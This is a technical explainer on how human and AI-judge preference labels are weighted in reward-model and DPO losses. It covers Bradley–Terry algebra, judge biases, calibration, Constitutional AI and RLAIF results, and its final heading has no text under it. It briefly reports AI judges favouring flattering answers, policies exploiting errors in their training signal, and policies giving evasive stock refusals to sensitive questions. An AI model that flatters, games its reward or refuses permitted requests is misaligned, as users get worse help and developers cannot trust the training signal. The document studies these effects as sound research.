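# Weighting mixed human and AI preference labels in reward model training

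## How human and AI preference labels enter a reward model's loss

A reward model gives a response a numerical score. Developers of AI assistants use one in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so developers train the reward model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as better.

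In early RLHF, people made the preference labels. Many training sets now add AI labels, made by a language model acting as a judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes one such set, in which human annotators make "gold" labels under a strict protocol and language models make "silver" labels conditioned on the human preferences. A reward model from that project came first in the ranking published in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models. The leading companies have not made public how they mix the two sources, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the exact balance in the latest models as unknown.

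Human and AI labels differ in price, error rate, and the direction of their errors. Anyone who trains a reward model on both has to decide how much weight each gets in the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The usual reward model is a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the model's final internal state into a single number. To get from pairwise labels to scores, trainers rely on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item i a strength pᵢ > 0 and assumes that a judge prefers item A to item B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Lambert derives the loss from there in a few lines. Write each strength as e^r, where r is the score, and divide top and bottom by e^(r_A):

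P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = σ(d), where d = r_A − r_B

Here σ is the logistic function and d is the reward gap. Only the gap matters, since adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities. A gap of 0 gives a preference probability of 50%, a gap of 0.85 gives 70% and a gap of 2.20 gives 90%.

Maximum likelihood then gives the Bradley–Terry loss for one comparison, −log σ(d), where d is the reward gap in favour of the response marked as better. Its derivative with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)), so a training step raises the gap in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the other response. That probability is 0.5 at a gap of 0. At a gap of 2.20 it is 0.1, so a comparison that the model already gets right hardly changes the model. At a gap of −2.20 it is 0.9. A wrong label on a pair that the model had ranked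 correctly and confidently therefore produces close to the largest possible gradient. This is one reason label errors do damage out of proportion to their share of the data.

A larger gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses always lowers the loss on a single comparison a little further, so no finite gap minimises it. In practice, conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the gap, as does the end of training. The fitted gap reflects how often labels favour one kind of response over another, and adding a second source of labels can change that rate.

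### AI judges, and two kinds of error

An AI judge is an ordinary language model prompted with instructions, the user's question and the two responses. The prompt for MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, instructs the judge to ignore the order and length of the responses, explain itself briefly, and end with a verdict of A, B or tie. Lambert recounts that in earlier work, researchers ended the prompt with "The answer is:" and compared the probabilities the model gave to the tokens A and B, which yields a number between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. Now the judge more commonly writes out its reasoning before picking a response.

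The main attraction of AI labels is their low price. Lambert estimates that a human label in 2026 costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while an AI label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than one cent. At these prices, 1,000 human labels cost at least about $1,000, and 9,000 AI labels cost less than $90. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) add in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* that people have trouble judging the results of tasks at which AI systems outperform them.

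Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Noise is random error, which can be modelled with a flip rate ε, the probability that a source reports the opposite of the true preference, whatever the content of the pair. If the true rate of preference for A is p, the labels favour A at the rate (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). With p = 0.70 and ε = 0.2, that rate is 0.62, and the fitted reward gap drops from 0.85 to 0.49. Random error pulls every rate towards one half but doesn't reverse a preference if ε is below one half. A trainer who knows ε can undo the effect by inverting the formula, which is the idea behind flip-rate corrections.

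Systematic bias is judge error that goes in the same direction on similar pairs. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured it with pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or agreement with the user. For each feature, they took the majority vote of three people on each of 100 pairs. People chose the flattering response about half the time, while three language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran a similar test with 30 pairs in which both responses had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other used markdown formatting (headings, bold type, lists). Two annotators preferred the markdown 57% of the time on average, and four of five AI judges preferred it 73 to 97% of the time. Thirty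 pairs and two annotators give only a rough estimate of the human rate, but the gap between humans and those four judges is large enough that it would remain even if the estimate were off by a good deal.

The bias depends on the judge. GPT-4o, the fifth judge in Soumik's test, chose markdown 53% of the time. When one response was a padded version of the other, Llama 3.3 70B strongly preferred the longer response and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter. Newer and stronger judges are less biased. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested how far a harmless padding string swayed verdicts, and the bias score fell from 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B to about 0.13 for MiniMax. But MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two responses swapped places. Such reversals count as random error if they favour the first and second positions equally often,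 and as systematic bias otherwise. Soumik's measure of position bias, a signed average over identical responses, was at most 0.04 for every judge, so those judges had little net preference for either position.

More labels reduce the effect of random error but not systematic bias. Additional votes from AI judges on the same pair reduce even random error less than independent votes would, because their errors are correlated. If n votes have errors with an average correlation ρ, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.206 among ten different judges, which makes their ten votes equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. For juries made up of copies of one Qwen3 model, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated correlations of 0.944 to 0.972. At those correlations,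 any number of votes carries at most as much information as about 1.06 independent votes.

Human labels also favor certain formats. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that annotators picked the response with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had it. Whether this counts as bias depends on the aim. A reward model meant to predict what people choose should reproduce the preference. If the aim is to reward answers that people would endorse on reflection, the human labels are biased, and comparing them with other human labels of the same kind won't reveal it. Most of the literature on mixing treats the human label as the standard, and bias here means distance from it.

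### One loss for both sources

A single formula covers nearly everything that researchers do with mixed labels. Fix an order for the two responses in each pair and let dᵢ be the score of the first minus the score of the second. Give each comparison a target qᵢ between 0 and 1, which states how probable it is that the first response is better, and a weight wᵢ ≥ 0:

L = Σ wᵢ · [ −qᵢ log σ(dᵢ) − (1 − qᵢ) log σ(−dᵢ) ]

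This is a weighted cross-entropy, which becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss when every weight is 1 and every target is 0 or 1. Its derivative with respect to dᵢ is wᵢ(σ(dᵢ) − qᵢ), so each comparison pushes the model's predicted probability towards qᵢ, and wᵢ scales the strength of that push. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) starts from the version in which the weights can vary but every target is 0 or 1. A source of labels can affect the loss in five places.

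- The number of comparisons. A trainer who pools 1,000 human and 9,000 AI labels, with every comparison counted equally, has given the judge 90% of the say without writing any weight down.
- The weight w. It can be one number for a whole source (a source weight) or one for each comparison (an example weight). Weights predate AI labels. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, annotators ranked between 4 and 9 responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. OpenAI divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs, since otherwise a prompt with nine responses would have had six times the influence of one with four.
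- The target q. A judge's probability for A can go in directly as a soft target. So can a hard verdict that the trainer has softened to allow for a known flip rate.
- An added term. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the gap inside σ when annotators had expressed a strong preference, and then dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk. Debiased losses instead add a correction to the total, which they estimate from doubly labelled pairs, those that carry both a human label and an AI label.
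- The order of training. If training ran until the loss reached its unique minimum, order would make no difference. Reward models usually see their data once, so what they see last can leave a stronger mark.

### A worked example

Suppose that in a large group of similar pairs, response A has a feature that response B lacks, such as markdown formatting. People prefer A in 70% of these pairs, and the AI judge prefers A in 90%. The training set holds 1,000 human labels and 9,000 AI labels for these pairs. The reward model gives every pair the same gap d because this feature is the only difference it detects between A and B.

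Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives σ(d) = Σwᵢqᵢ / Σwᵢ. The fitted probability is simply the weighted average of the labels. With human labels at weight 1, and AI labels at the weight in the first column, the numbers are these:

| Weight on each AI label | AI labels count for | Fitted preference for A | Fitted gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (human labels only) | 0 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
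| 1/90 | 100 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| 1/9 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 1 (pooling) | 9,000 | 0.88 | 1.99 |
| AI labels only | – | 0.90 | 2.20 |

Pooling the labels gives (700 + 8,100) / 10,000 = 0.88, close to the judge's own rate of 0.90. Weighting each judge label by 1/9 gives the two sources equal total weight and lowers the result to (700 + 900) / 2,000 = 0.80. Random flips of a 70% preference give a rate between 30% and 70%, so they can't explain the judge's 90%. A correction based only on flip rates would therefore correct for the wrong thing.

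The fit's distance from the human rate is always 0.20 times the AI labels' share of the total weight, so any positive weight leaves some of the bias in place. To bring the fit within 0.01 of the human rate, the AI share has to fall to 5%, which means weighting each AI label at about 1/171. At that weight, the 9,000 AI labels count as much as about 53 human labels, which leaves little reason to collect them.

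There is no reason to use AI labels in this group, because 1,000 human labels already fix the rate to within about 0.015 (one standard error). With only 10 human and 90 AI labels on such pairs, the typical error (root mean square) of the human-only estimate is about 0.145. Giving the AI labels a source weight of 1/9 adds a bias of 0.10 but halves the random error, which lowers the typical error to about 0.12. Full pooling, with a weight of 1, raises it to 0.18. Biased labels can therefore reduce error where human labels are scarce, at a weight well below 1, and the best weight depends on how many human labels cover the region. Real training sets have some regions with many human labels and others with few, which is an argument against using a single source weight.

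Adding a term to d for the AI labels can correct the judge's lean towards A, which weighting those labels cannot do. In log-odds, the scale of d, the judge favours A by 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35 more than humans do. If the trainer knew this and used σ(d + 1.35) in place of σ(d) for the AI labels, the loss on those labels alone would be lowest at d = 0.85, the human gap. The difficulty is finding the right offset for every kind of pair on which the judge leans.

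Driss and colleagues got a result similar to the pooled row of the table with real data. They trained on 45,000 human labels and 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash, all at weight 1, and the held-out loss was no better than with the 45,000 human labels alone.

The example also shows that counts and weights are interchangeable in expectation. Nine thousand AI labels at weight 1/9 have the same expected loss as a random thousand of them at weight 1, and the same optimum on average. Weighting wastes less data because it averages over nine times as many labels. Similarly, giving each human label a weight of 9 produces the same total loss as including nine copies of it, though the copies spread the effect over several smaller steps.

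Weights can lose much of their effect in large neural networks. Byrd and Lipton, in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), trained image classifiers with different weights on different classes and found that the weights had little effect in the end, so long as the network could separate its training data. This held even when they flipped 5% of the labels. Once a network has memorised every hard label, the term σ(d) − q in the gradient w(σ(d) − q) is close to zero for all of them, so multiplying it by w changes little. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that weights do shape the early phase of training and that regularisation restores part of their effect. Reward models mostly stay in that early phase because they are commonly trained for a single pass over the data. Malik and colleagues found that more than one pass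 can help, but a source weight of 1/9 may no longer act like 1/9 by the third pass.

### Two labels on one pair

Some pairs carry a human label and an AI label. Suppose the human label has weight w_h and marks A as better, and the AI label has weight w_a and marks B. The two losses add up to

−w_h log σ(d) − w_a log σ(−d) = (w_h + w_a) · [ −q̄ log σ(d) − (1 − q̄) log σ(−d) ], with q̄ = w_h / (w_h + w_a)

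The right-hand side is the loss for one comparison with a soft target q̄ and a weight of w_h + w_a. If the two labels are soft, with targets q_h and q_a, the same algebra gives their weighted mean, q̄ = (w_h q_h + w_a q_a) / (w_h + w_a). This identity holds exactly for each pair at every value of d, so the gradients also agree at every step of training.

With weights of 1 and 1/9, a human label for A and an AI label for B are equivalent to a soft target of 0.9 for A. If the model could fit this pair in isolation, the reward gap between A and B would settle at 2.20, whereas the human label alone would push it up without limit. Blending labels is therefore equivalent to weighting sources on doubly labelled pairs, provided the blended comparison keeps the total weight w_h + w_a. If the trainer instead gives each blended comparison a weight of 1, doubly labelled pairs lose influence relative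 to the rest of the data.

### Losses written for DPO

Much of the research on noisy or mixed labels uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains the policy on preference pairs directly and skips the separate reward model. It starts from a fact about RLHF with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The best policy π under that penalty is proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β), where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so this term cancels in the gap:

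d = β · [ log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − log(π(B) / π_ref(B)) ]

DPO trains π by minimizing −log σ(d) with this d. Weights, soft targets, flip-rate corrections and margins all change the loss through q, w or a shift in d, and none of them depends on how d is computed. Replacing this d with r_A − r_B therefore turns a DPO loss into a reward model loss, and the reverse substitution also works.

The algebra carries over from DPO to reward models, but experimental results may not. DPO trains a policy, so its results are usually about the text that the policy writes. According to Zhong and colleagues, β log(π / π_ref) generally does worse as a reward model than an explicit reward model does. A weighting scheme that improved a DPO policy is reasonable to try on a reward model, but it may not produce the same gain.

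### Three measures of success

Studies of mixed labels report their results in three ways. Agreement is the share of held-out human labels for which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the human preferred. Held-out loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on the same labels. Policy quality is how good the responses are when the reward model is used to train a policy or to pick the best of several samples.

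Agreement with held-out human labels and held-out loss can lead to different conclusions, as the worked example shows. Every model in the table gives A the higher score, so they all agree with held-out human labels 70% of the time. Their held-out losses are 0.611 with human labels alone, 0.639 with the source weight of 1/9, and 0.726 with pooling. Pooling therefore doesn't reduce agreement, but its loss is higher than the 0.693 that a model would get by giving all responses the same score.

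Agreement rates also fail to reveal bias when they are used to choose a judge. If labels are independent given the rates in the example, the judge's label matches a person's label on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of pairs, while a second person's label would match the first's on only 58%. The biased judge looks more reliable than a human annotator because its label nearly always matches the majority's. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns, based on empirical results, that accuracy against human preferences can hide the idiosyncrasies of individual judges, and recommends measuring the biases of interest separately.

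Policy quality depends on the size of the reward gap d between responses A and B. By the formula behind DPO, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of writing A over B by e^(d/β). With β = 0.5, the human-only gap of 0.85 multiplies these odds by about 5.4, and the pooled gap of 1.99 multiplies them by about 54. Both reward models score the same response higher, but the pooled one yields a policy that uses markdown almost everywhere.

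Other properties of a reward model affect the policy without affecting agreement. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) treats the spread of scores among the policy's own responses as separate from accuracy, and trains five reward models on different data mixes to vary both. Dividing every score by 100 would not change agreement, but it would give the learning algorithm almost no signal unless someone rescaled the scores. Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark score tracks quality well when the reward model picks the best of several samples. The score was a weaker guide for reinforcement learning, because results could drop sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model families.

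Policy quality is also hard to measure because AI judges often grade the policy's responses, since they cost less than human graders. If the grading judge has the same preferences as the judge that produced the training labels, a policy trained on pooled human and AI labels will score well for habits that human labels would have discouraged.

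## Constitutional AI: one label source for each goal, with soft AI labels

Human and AI labels can share a training set without covering the same pairs. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic divided the labels by goal. People judged which responses were more helpful, and a language model judged which were less harmful. The researchers trained one reward model on 135,296 human comparisons and 182,831 AI comparisons, so AI labels made up 57% of the data. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) kept the same division for a 175-billion-parameter reward model.

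The "constitution" is a list of 16 principles about harm, which replaced human labels on that subject. The researchers first had a model answer provocative prompts, criticise its own answers in light of a principle and rewrite them. They fine-tuned a new assistant on the rewrites, then had it write two responses to each of 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful behaviour. People wrote 42,496 of those prompts, and a language model wrote the rest.

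The AI judge was usually a pretrained language model with no further training as an assistant. Its prompt contained a few solved examples, the conversation, one principle drawn at random, and the two responses as options (A) and (B). One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers took the model's probabilities for (A) and (B) and rescaled them to sum to 1. If (A) has probability 0.30 and (B) has 0.20, the target is q = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6.

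### What a soft target does

With a target of 0.6, the derivative of the loss with respect to the reward gap d is σ(d) − 0.6, so training raises the gap when σ(d) is below 0.6 and lowers it when σ(d) is above 0.6.

| Reward gap d | Model's probability σ(d) | Derivative with q = 1 | Derivative with q = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2.20 | 0.10 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| 0.41 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0 |
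| 2.20 | 0.90 | −0.10 | +0.30 |

Unlike the hard label, the soft target stops pushing at 0.41, the log-odds of 0.6, and it pushes a larger gap back down.

It is tempting to read a soft target as a hard label with a smaller weight, but that is only half of what it does. For q of at least 0.5, the loss splits exactly into two terms:

−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d) = (2q − 1) · [−log σ(d)] + (1 − q) · [−log σ(d) − log σ(−d)]

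The first term is the loss for a hard label, with weight 2q − 1, which is 0.2 for q = 0.6. The second term is lowest at d = 0, so it pulls the two scores together whichever response is better. At q = 0.5 the first term is zero, and the pair trains the model to score both responses equally.

Pulling the reward gap towards zero is right if people are evenly split, but wrong if the judge can't tell which response they prefer. Suppose 90% of people prefer A, and a judge that lacks the relevant knowledge gives A a probability of 0.6. The soft target then pulls the gap from 2.20 towards 0.41 and works against any human labels on similar pairs. A hard label for A with an example weight of 0.2 would have a derivative of only −0.02 at a gap of 2.20, so the gap would barely change. The judge's confidence is therefore a good target when it estimates how people divide, but it is safer as a weight when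 it mostly reflects the limits of the judge's knowledge.

Bai and colleagues report that soft labels led to "much better results" than hard ones, though they give no figures for the difference. They suspect this was because the judge's probabilities were close to correct.

### Clamping

In a second version, the judge reasoned in writing before it answered. The researchers used their helpful assistant as the judge because it wrote better reasoning than a pretrained model. Reasoning improved the accuracy of the larger models on a test of 438 comparisons, but it also pushed the soft labels close to 0 or 1, because the judge usually named its choice in the reasoning. Policies trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses.

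Averaging over several separately written arguments per pair would have made the probabilities somewhat less extreme, but it would have taken several times as much compute. The researchers instead clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range. Their impression, again qualitative, was that a range of 20 to 80% improved results slightly and 40 to 60% improved them further, so they used 40 to 60% for their main results.

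If the judge's probabilities are nearly all close to 0 or 1, clamping them to 0.4–0.6 turns almost every target into 0.4 or 0.6, which keeps the direction of the verdict but discards the judge's confidence. The result is the same as softening each hard verdict for a flip rate of 0.4, which is implausibly high for a judge worth using. Clamping is easier to understand as a limit on the reward gap. A gap of 4.60 best fits a target of 0.99, and a gap of 0.41 best fits a target of 0.6. By the formula behind DPO with β = 0.5, the first gap multiplies the policy's odds of writing the favoured response by about 9,800 and the second by 2.25. This is consistent with the finding that unclamped labels led to extreme responses.

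Clamping may also have shifted the balance between the two goals. When each source covers its own kind of pair, a source weight has little effect, because multiplying every weight in a group by the same factor doesn't change the fitted probability Σwᵢqᵢ / Σwᵢ. Clamping does change the fit, because it changes the qᵢ. If the human labels were hard, each had a gradient magnitude of 0.5 at the start of training, compared with 0.1 for a clamped AI label. The 182,831 AI labels then had about the same total initial gradient magnitude as 36,600 hard labels.

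### Calibration of the judge's probabilities

A judge is calibrated if people prefer A in 80% of the pairs for which it gives A a probability of 0.8, and likewise for every other probability. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of miscalibration. To compute it, researchers group predictions into bins by probability, take the absolute difference between the average predicted probability and the rate at which people preferred A in each bin, and average those differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

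The case for soft labels in 2022 rested on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). In that paper, many of the same researchers found that large pretrained models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but that assistants trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated. Applying a temperature of 2.5, which means dividing the log-odds by 2.5, largely fixed this on three tests. This changes a probability of 0.98 to 0.83, for example.

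Most judges today are assistants trained with reinforcement learning, and many reason before they answer, so the 2022 recipe needs a correction. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities when it chose between two responses. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation was 0.065 without written reasoning and 0.002 with it. Leaving out the reasoning restores some spread but can reduce accuracy. On the same benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 68.6% without reasoning, while GPT-4o's rose from 88.6% to 90.5%.

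*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) attributes the overconfidence to the reasoning, because the model has already written down its decision there and the final token only repeats it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about judges that must fill in a reasoning field before giving a verdict.

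Overconfidence also makes the probabilities nearly useless as weights. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of search relevance, found that the model Gemma averaged 0.979 confidence when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong. Under the weight 2q − 1, a wrong verdict would count 97% as much as a right one, on average. On about three quarters of the tied pairs, confidence exceeded 0.95 in both presentation orders even though the two verdicts contradicted each other. Averaging the probabilities over both orders gives such pairs a target near 0.5, which reflects doubt that neither probability shows alone.

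*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists three ways to get a probability from a judge: reading the probabilities of its answer tokens, averaging repeated verdicts, or asking it to state a number. On 490 pairs, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found an average calibration error across bins of 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. Where the token probabilities gave response A an average 3% chance of winning, it won 31% of the time.

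*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared all three methods and two corrections on the same 1,000 prompts. The first correction, temperature scaling, fits a single temperature T to held-out labels. The second retrains the judge by reinforcement learning with the reward 1 − (p − y)², where p is the judge's stated probability and y is a label of 0 or 1. The expected reward is highest when p equals the true preference rate, so the training needs only one label per pair.

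| Source of the probability | ECE, Gemma-2-9B | ECE, Qwen-2.5-7B | Squared error, Gemma | Squared error, Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer tokens | 0.1285 | 0.2102 | 0.1162 | 0.1775 |
| Average of 30 verdicts | 0.1374 | 0.2075 | 0.1217 | 0.1840 |
| Stated after reasoning | 0.0869 | 0.1693 | 0.1065 | 0.1571 |
| Answer tokens, temperature scaling | 0.0827 | 0.1529 | 0.0839 | 0.1173 |
| Stated, after reinforcement learning | 0.0879 | 0.1015 | 0.0764 | 0.0893 |

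The squared error matters more for training because it measures how far each probability is from that pair's preference rate. Temperature scaling accounts for most of the improvement for Gemma and much of it for Qwen, and it takes almost no compute. However, the preference rates came from Gemini 2.5 Flash answering as various personas, so the table measures fit to a simulated population.

Averaging repeated labels from one AI judge helps little, as one would expect when the judge's errors are correlated. *Learning LLM Preference over Intra-Dialogue Pairs* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) averaged up to 30 labels from Claude 3 Sonnet on whether a line of dialogue expressed an intent, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.22 to 0.17.

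### A calibrated judge can still be biased

Liu and colleagues also state that a calibrated score can replace the true label without biasing the gradient. For a reward model, the score must be calibrated within every kind of pair the model can distinguish, not just on average.

A judge might give response A a probability of 0.8 in every pair across two equally large groups. In the first group, only A uses markdown, and people prefer A 70% of the time. In the second, neither response uses markdown, and people prefer A 90% of the time. People prefer A in 80% of all pairs, so the judge is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. A reward model trained on the judge's soft labels learns a reward gap of 1.39 in both groups, whereas human labels would have given 0.85 in the first and 2.20 in the second. The reward model therefore inherits the judge's bias towards markdown, and no single temperature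 can remove it.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats judge bias this way, as miscalibration within groups. Its method uses human labels to find the kinds of pairs on which a judge's stated probabilities are miscalibrated, and corrects each kind separately. With an open 30-billion-parameter model as the judge and five preference datasets, the median error fell by about 64% for position bias, 60% for length bias and 46% for a judge's bias towards its own model family. Agreement with human labels rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, and log loss fell by about 24%. In all 14 combinations of dataset and bias, the method beat corrections that apply one adjustment to every pair.

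These gains depend on having many human labels. The remaining position error was 2.8% on a dataset with 73,900 comparisons, but 13.4% on one with 709. A trainer with only a few hundred human labels can fit a temperature reliably, but probably not a separate correction for every bias.

There is less evidence that better calibration leads to better trained models. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) built a judge of mathematical answers, averaged its probabilities over option orders and fitted a two-parameter correction on 1,024 labelled answers. They then used the output directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. The judge's ECE was 0.074, against 0.141 for one that read answer tokens from the same base model and had the same correction. The policy's score on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, level with training on the answer key. But they found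 only partial support for their hypothesis, which included the prediction that this policy would beat one trained with the answer-token judge. On problems the policy mostly failed, the judge's average probability of a correct answer was 0.28, while the true rate was 0.17, so a correction fitted on one mix of cases can fail on a harder one. They also tested their own company's model, on a task with right answers rather than preferences.

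Two results from other settings favour soft targets over hard ones. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) fits Bradley–Terry ratings of language models to soft targets σ(βs), where s is the difference between the judge's scores, and β is set using human comparisons. Fitting soft targets took less data than fitting hard verdicts. In DPO-style training, *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) found that soft labels reduced over-optimization, in which a policy exploits errors in its training signal. However, in the same experiments, mixing the losses for the two possible labels, as the cross-entropy above does, produced worse text than a loss built on weighted geometric averages, even though it matched the preference rates much better.

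### Results against human labels for both goals

Bai and colleagues compared policies trained with AI harmlessness labels to policies whose reward model learned from human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers talked with two models at a time and chose the better response. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, across 24 training snapshots. At a given level of helpfulness, the policies trained with AI labels were less harmful. They were also virtually never evasive, while the policies trained only on human labels often answered sensitive questions with a stock refusal. Written reasoning with clamping made the policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. With too much training, the policies became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers.

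The comparison favoured the AI labels for reasons that have little to do with who made them. The people who made the harmlessness labels were told to pick the more harmless response, which probably rewarded evasion. The people who later tested the policies were told to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, so the human labels followed a different standard from the test. The AI-label runs also started from the assistant fine-tuned on rewritten answers, while the others started from a pretrained model, and that head start may explain part of the advantage.

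Even a perfectly matched test of these policies could not separate the effect of label source from the effect of goal, because every helpfulness comparison in the reward model's data had a human label and every harmlessness comparison had an AI label. If the model scored helpfulness more accurately than harmlessness, the cause could be the human labels or helpfulness being easier to score. The researchers noted that they could have mixed both sources for both goals, but they left out human harmlessness labels to show that the method worked without them. Their result supports AI labels as a workable substitute for human labels on harmlessness. Finding out which source is better, or whether a mixture beats both, requires applying both sources to the same task. Lee and colleagues later did this for summarization, comparing soft-label AI feedback with human feedback.

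## Pooling both sources at a fixed ratio: the summarization experiments

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), by Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google, compared human and AI labels on the same response pairs, so the label source no longer depended on the goal, as it had in Constitutional AI. The researchers used public datasets of human comparisons: about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and over 40,000 pairs of assistant responses each for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each task they trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on soft labels from PaLM 2 L, a large Google model. PaLM 2 L judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two sets of preference probabilities to get the soft label.

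Each reward model then provided the reward for training a policy with reinforcement learning. For summarization and helpfulness, human raters compared the policy's outputs with those of the baseline, the same model before reinforcement learning. For harmlessness, they marked each response as harmless or harmful.

| Task | Agreement with held-out human labels: trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels | Policy result: human labels | Policy result: AI labels |
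| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | beats baseline 73% of the time | 71% |
| Helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% | beats baseline 64% of the time | 63% |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% of responses harmless | 88% |

The reward models trained on human labels agreed with held-out human labels more often than those trained on AI labels on every task, by 2.4 to 8.2 percentage points. Yet the resulting policies were about equal on summarization and helpfulness, where raters preferred the AI-label policy in 50% and 52% of direct comparisons. On harmlessness, the AI-label policy was clearly better.

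The agreement test favours human labels. The held-out labels come from the same annotation project as the human training labels, so a reward model trained on those labels can score higher by learning the annotators' habits as well as their judgements of quality. The raters who later compared the policies may not share those habits. Lee and colleagues also found a case, using AI labels alone, where the reward model with higher agreement led to the less preferred policy. A short judge prompt produced a reward model with 77.9% agreement and a detailed prompt with written reasoning produced one with 74.2%, but raters preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time.

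### The pooling experiment

Lee and colleagues report in an appendix that they also trained a summarization reward model on human-labelled and AI-labelled data combined. Raters preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained with human labels alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a direct comparison of the two policies, the mixed one won 48% of the time.

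Reinforcement learning had made the summaries longer, which raters tend to like, so the researchers also estimated win rates at equal length. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, and used its prediction for a ratio of 1. The corrected win rates over the baseline were 61% for mixed labels and 67% for human labels, and the mixed policy's win rate in the direct comparison fell to 46%. The researchers report no significance test for the corrected figures. Pooling didn't help in this experiment, and the results weakly suggest that it hurt.

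Lee and colleagues don't give the number of AI labels or make clear which pairs the AI labelled. They first describe sampling new summaries from the baseline and the human-label policy, but then say that PaLM 2 L labelled the existing human preference dataset. If the second description is correct, the AI mostly labelled pairs that people had already labelled, and the ratio of AI to human labels was about one to one.

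In that case, the loss may explain why pooling added nothing. When a pair has both a human and an AI label, pooling effectively averages the two targets. If the human chose A, a judge probability of 0.8 for A gives a target of 0.9, and a probability of 0.2 gives 0.6. Pooling therefore softens the human label when the judge gives the human's choice a probability below 1, but it adds no new responses to the reward model's training data.

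Softening a label helps when the annotator made a mistake and hurts when the judge did. In a sample of summary pairs on which the annotators were confident, PaLM 2 L matched the human label 78% of the time. Human annotators agree with each other on about 73 to 77% of pairs in this dataset, so both sources must make many errors. But with about 92,000 human labels, much of the annotators' random error already averages out across similar pairs, while one-to-one pooling adds half of the judge's systematic bias to the fitted preference.

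Lee and colleagues suggested two other designs that might do better, but tested neither. One is to collect far more AI labels than human ones, and the other is to train with AI feedback first and human feedback afterwards.

### West-of-N: new pairs from half the human labels

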